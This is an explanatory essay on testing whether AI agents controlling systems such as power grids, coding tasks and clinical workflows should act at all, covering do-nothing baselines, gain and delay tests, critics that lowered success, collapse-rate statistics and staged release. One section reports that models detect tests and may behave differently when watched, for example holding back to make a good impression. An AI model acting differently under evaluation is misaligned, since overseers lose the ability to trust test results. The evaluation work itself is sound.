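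Some current agents already make this kind of repeated selection. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one language model proposed four or eight actions at every turn and another chose the best. This raised success on long computer tasks by 5–10%, and the agents needed fewer turns. The study did not measure harm. Picking the best of eight makes any action at most eight times as likely, about the same limit as q = 1/8. Over 50 turns, however, the limit for a whole sequence of actions is a factor of 8^50, a number with 46 digits, which gives no protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also warns that, in best-of-N sampling generally, more candidates give a flawed choosing model more chances to pick one that exploits its flaws.

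The bound still holds if the agent chooses only once, by picking a complete control rule from a trusted set and then following it. Carey's experiments work this way. Finding enough trusted examples is difficult, though. Carey had 380 recorded games for the pinball task, so the best 1% was about four games.

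## Testing whether an agent should act at all

Caps and waiting periods make an agent less dangerous, but they don't show whether the system would do better without it. To find out, a tester has to run the same system through the same disturbances with the agent controlling it, with a simple fixed rule controlling it, and with no intervention. The run with no intervention is the baseline for judging whether the agent helps. The fixed rule tests whether the agent is worth its complexity, because an agent that does better than the baseline may still do no better than a few lines of code.

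### Quiet cases, urgent cases and long runs

Researchers who train AI agents to run power grids have used both comparisons for years. Many of them work on a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which an agent keeps a simulated grid working, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. An agent that does nothing scores zero. Even then the grid isn't entirely on its own, because the simulator continues to control voltage and balance generation with demand, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

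In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), the simulated grid got through 59.8% of days without any action. A simple rule, which acted only when a line was heavily loaded and then tried to reduce the heaviest load, completed 99.7%. An agent that never acts would have scored 100% on a test of only the days that needed no action, and zero on a test of the rest. A fair test needs both cases that require action and cases that don't, which is why Liu and colleagues paired their tasks and Gloaguen and colleagues used both fixed and partly fixed bugs.

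A learning agent can score only slightly higher than the simple-rule arm of a test. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), a learning agent scored 49.12 and the best rule-based agent 48.90. An earlier version of the rules had scored 38.44. Much of the improvement came from returning the grid to its original layout whenever it was safe, which undid the agent's own interventions. Since the first competition, nearly all the learning agents have also had a dead band based on how heavily the lines are loaded.

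Runs must also last long enough for delayed effects to appear. In the earlier run with a gain of 1.0 and a delay of two steps, the controller looks better than no controller at step 3 but much worse by step 5. Inventories in Sterman's beer games swung in cycles of about 21 weeks. Several tests of language models lasted only 20 weeks, so those tests may have ended before a full cycle.

### Scaling the actions and delaying the readings

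Two tests from control engineering measure how close an agent is to causing oscillation. Both need only a small program placed between the agent and the system. In the scaling test, the program multiplies every action by a factor, which the tester raises until the system oscillates. In the delay test, the program delays the agent's readings by increasing amounts.

Suppose an agent in the running model has a gain of 0.5. By the limits worked out earlier, it has a twofold margin with a one-step delay and a margin of about 1.3 with a two-step delay, and it is unstable with a three-step delay. An agent that normally works with a one-step delay can therefore tolerate either doubled actions or one extra step of delay, but not both.

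Close to the limit, the result takes a long time to appear. The table shows the agent's swings at a delay of two steps.

| Actions multiplied by | Gain | Swings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | Halve every 9 steps |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | Halve every 32 steps |
| 1.3 | 0.65 | Double every 450 steps |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | Double every 30 steps |

A tester who stopped after 50 steps would conclude that a factor of 1.3 was safe. It is better to record how quickly the swings fade at each factor. At 1.2 they already fade less than a third as fast as at 1.0, so the tester can see the limit approaching before the system reaches it.

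It is also useful to scale the actions down, with zero as the do-nothing arm. A system that is stable when left alone will stay stable at zero. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 per step when nobody acts, and the delay is one step, the same agent keeps the system stable only while its actions are scaled by between 0.2 and 2. A lower limit like this shows that the system depends on its controller, even if it seemed stable on its own through years of uneventful operation. Reducing the actions gradually is a safer way to discover this than switching the agent off.

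Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, used both tests to choose controllers for a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. They found each limit by binary search, running the controller for five seconds at a time. Some controllers passed these short runs but failed in longer ones. The researchers trained controllers in simulation, then tested them on a real pendulum. Controllers selected for performance alone failed in 80% of runs, compared with 32% for those also selected to tolerate delay and none for those also selected to tolerate weakened actions. The pendulum falls over when left alone, so actions that are too weak can let it fall. The study used one small device and 25 runs per method, but the differences are large.

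A margin measured near the target may not hold for large movements. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) calculates that a drone flown by a neural network should tolerate a delay of 63.8 milliseconds while hovering. In a simulated flight with a delay of 36 milliseconds, the drone could neither follow its path nor hover at the end.

Many actions of language-model agents, such as sending an email, have no size that a tester could scale up. The tester can still delay what the agent reads, and can raise the total gain by adding copies of the agent or letting it act more often.

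### Accurate warnings that lowered success

An AI agent working on a task is also a system that may recover when left alone. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents using desktop software and websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without outside help. The typical recovery took two or three steps, so a late warning will often be redundant, though the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

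*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such warnings help. This is the study mentioned at the start, in which a more specific warning made one agent's results worse. The critic, a small language model, was good at predicting failure. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

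When the estimated risk passed a threshold, the critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. It could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four versions. The tasks came from HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (research and tool use) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores).

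| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, range of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 9–14% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23–31% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12–17% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 7–9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 13–16% |
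| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 15–17% |

On HotPotQA, even the best version cut MiniMax's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Smaller differences there mean less, because the test could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. On GAIA, which had only 30 tasks, the smallest change it could reliably detect was 12 points.

All the damage the researchers traced came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, on tasks it would otherwise have solved immediately. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*, Qwen knew the answer, but the critic intervened, so Qwen began a search. The search prompted another intervention, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax failed to give any answer in 3.3% of its HotPotQA runs without the critic and in 46.1% with it.

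The study also tested simple rules for when to intervene. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% without intervention and 53% under a rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step. With the critic, it was 51% at the normal threshold and 54% at the best one. A critic more than 20 times as large predicted failures no better, and even perfect predictions would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points.

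### The failure rate at which intervention pays

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail when nobody intervenes. Suppose intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures and spoils a share *d* of the successes. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

The first term is the gain from rescues and the second is the loss from spoiled successes. Intervention helps only if the total is positive, which means p(r + d) > d, or

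p > d / (r + d)

In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. Intervention turned 7 of these failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures, so *r* was 17% and *d* was 19%. At these rates, intervention helps only if the failure rate is above 53%, and Qwen's was 42%.

ALFWorld was the opposite case. In a pilot with 50 tasks, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, which gives a threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. Intervention helped even though it spoiled more than half of the successes, because the agent rarely succeeded on its own.

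The pilot was less conclusive than this suggests. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, 16 of which succeeded without the critic. Intervention would then have turned 9 of those successes into failures and 16 of the 134 failures into successes. If improvement and harm were equally likely, at least 16 of the 25 changed outcomes would be improvements about 11% of the time. The 2.8-point gain in the full test was also below the 4 points that the test could reliably detect. The study is much stronger evidence that intervention can do harm than that it can help.

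For a single experiment, the rule only restates that rescues must outnumber spoiled successes. It becomes useful when the failure rate changes but *r* and *d* stay the same, for example if the agent gets easier tasks. However, *d* was about three times as high on ALFWorld as on HotPotQA for the same agent, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying estimates from one field to another.

Chance also inflates the rates of both rescued and spoiled tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. If a tester compared two runs of this agent with no intervention in either, many tasks would appear rescued and many spoiled. A tester can measure this effect by running the do-nothing arm twice and counting the outcomes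 that change.

### Steering a run or choosing among finished runs

A critic can also pick the best of several attempts after the agent finishes them. Vasudev and colleagues calculated the most each approach could gain on HotPotQA with a perfect critic.

| Agent | Undoing actions only in runs that would fail | Choosing the better of two finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |
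| GLM-4.7 | +4.7 points | +6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | +4.0 points | +11.0 points |

Choosing can't derail a run that is going well. But a real critic would produce smaller gains than these figures. When the researchers had their critic choose between a successful and a failed run by the same agent, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and only 2 of 8 for Qwen.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026), a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared the two approaches on a process that was already unstable. It used a system of AI agents that detects symptoms in doctors' notes and rewrites its own instructions to correct its mistakes, loosening the criteria after missing patients and tightening them after raising false alarms. For "brain fog" after Covid, which appeared in 3% of the notes, the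 share of cases the system found swung between all and none over seven rounds of revision.

The researchers then added a guiding agent, which ordered a change of direction whenever a round brought no improvement. In a separate version, a selector agent acted only after all seven rounds, choosing the instructions that had done best on the notes used for revision. The table gives F1 scores on 200 other notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most cases and raises few false alarms.

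| Symptom | First round | Seventh round, no guidance | Best with guiding agent | Selector's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For brain fog, the guiding agent raised the score on the notes used for revision to 0.47, but the score on the other notes fell to zero because the system fit the revision notes too closely. For the two more common symptoms, the guided system did better than the unguided system did in its seventh round. According to the Massachusetts General Hospital group's plain-language account, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), guidance made the oscillations more intense, but the paper reports that guidance reduced them on the notes used for revision.

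The evidence on brain fog is also thin, since 3% of 200 notes is about six patients. The selector picked the first round for all three symptoms, so in this study a do-nothing arm that stopped revising after that round would have done as well as the best intervention.

Steering can work when the guidance is good. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a trained monitor called HiSentinel raised the number of programming tasks solved from 15 to 22 out of 50, rescuing eight tasks and spoiling one. A rival monitor intervened about as often but rescued one task and spoiled six. By the rule above, HiSentinel would do more good than harm at any failure rate above about 23%, while its rival would do so only above about 93%. The critic in *Opera* (2026) also improved results, and most of its reviews ended with the advice to continue.

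Claims that an intervention helped, like claims that it did harm, need to be tested against runs without the intervention. For *Cadence* (2026), two experts reviewed 246 solved coding tasks and judged that a monitor's intervention had been decisive in 112 of them, but they were guessing what the agent would have done alone. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) shows how such a guess can be wrong. One agent kept reading code without writing a fix, so a monitor gave it correct advice at step 14, and the agent then failed. Without the monitor, the same agent read until step 24 and then solved the problem.

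When an agent's runs have real consequences, as in operating a power grid, its operators can't run it several times and keep only the best result. They have to choose beforehand among plans or control rules that the agent has tried in a simulator.

### Collapses too rare for an average to show

An agent can improve the average result while making collapse more likely. Suppose a system scores 90 in an ordinary run and 0 if it collapses, which happens in 2% of runs when nobody acts. An agent raises the ordinary score to 96 and the collapse rate to 6%. The average rises from 88.2 to 90.2, although collapses are three times as common. If a collapse scores −100 instead of 0, the average is 86.2 without the agent and 84.2 with it. A test report should therefore give the collapse rate separately from the average.

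Measuring that rate takes many runs. At the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two collapse rates. For 2% and 6% this gives 373, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 375.

| Collapse rates | Runs needed per arm |
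|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 6% | 375 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,800 |

Most of the agent studies described above used far fewer runs per setting. An agent that collapses in 6% of runs would show no collapse in 29% of 20-run tests. Even 375 runs without a collapse would only show, with 95% confidence, that the collapse rate is below about 0.8%.

Testers need fewer runs if they apply identical disturbances with and without the agent. If the system collapses under the agent whenever it would have collapsed anyway, and also in another 4% of runs, about 200 pairs of runs are enough to detect the difference. For rarer failures, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes running a version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for how much more likely the failures were. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment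 Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a statistical method for limiting the probability of failures that nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't account for how severe a failure is and leaves groups of interacting agents to future work.

A single run can also mislead about ordinary performance, as the beer-game agents showed. Bjarnason and co-authors found that an agent's overall score across all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run, even with the model's deliberate randomness switched off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration seemed to beat another by 0.3 on a task, but both scored 0.8 on every repeated run.

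### Simulators and agents that recognize tests

Almost nobody can run hundreds of trials that end in real collapse, so most of this testing has to happen in a simulator, which may have the same errors as the agent. If the simulator has a one-step delay and the real system has three, an agent with a gain of 0.5 passes with a twofold margin and then makes the real system oscillate. The delay test would catch this by showing that the agent can't tolerate two extra steps, but it only covers the kinds of error that testers thought to include. Before relying on a simulator, testers should check that it reproduces how quickly the real system recovered from past disturbances.

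An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best in their family. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the results don't show whether they would act on it.

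There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes Anthropic work in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made harmful actions more likely in some cases. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. A test of restraint could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often an agent would intervene in a real system, since the agent might hold back to make a good impression or act freely because nothing in a simulation is real.

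One test is to let the agent watch the real system and record what it would do, without acting. This uses real data but removes the feedback that causes overcorrection. If a deviation faded by itself, an agent that reacts too strongly given its delay would propose smaller and smaller corrections. Each would look sensible, even though carrying them out would make the system oscillate. The test can reveal a wrong reading or an absurd action, but it can't show that the system would stay stable once the agent acts.

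### Releasing an agent in stages

The final test is therefore a limited release. Operators can apply the factor from the scaling test, starting with a tenth of each action the agent chooses and raising the share in stages, each longer than the slowest delayed effect. If there are many similar sites, they can assign the agent to some of them at random and leave the others as they are. With a single system, such as a national grid, they can alternate periods with and without the agent. The effects of one period have to fade before measurement begins in the next. In the running model, nine-tenths of a deviation disappears in about 22 steps. Alternating is safe only if the system is stable without the agent, or if its human operators take over during the periods without it.

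Agents can also randomize interventions within a run. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomly gave a coding agent either a neutral note or an intervention after each of its first five failed attempts, so one run yielded several comparisons.

Early stages can give false reassurance when agents share a system. In the earlier example of gains that add up, one or two agents steadied the system, but four made it unstable. A company that doubled the number of agents at each stage would see two good results and then a failure, with no warning except that the second agent brought no improvement.

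A limited release is also too small to measure how often rare collapses happen. Fifty sites would have about one collapse at a rate of 2% and three at 6%, a difference too small to act on. Operators should decide in advance to withdraw the agent if deviations start to fade more slowly or the variance rises above that of the sites without the agent, since both can happen well before a collapse.

Operators should separately test withdrawing the agent at every stage, by scaling its actions down to zero and checking that the system returns to its baseline or that the staff can still run it. If the system doesn't return to its baseline, the agent has become part of what keeps it stable, and switching the agent off in an emergency could cause the collapse that the shutdown was meant to prevent.
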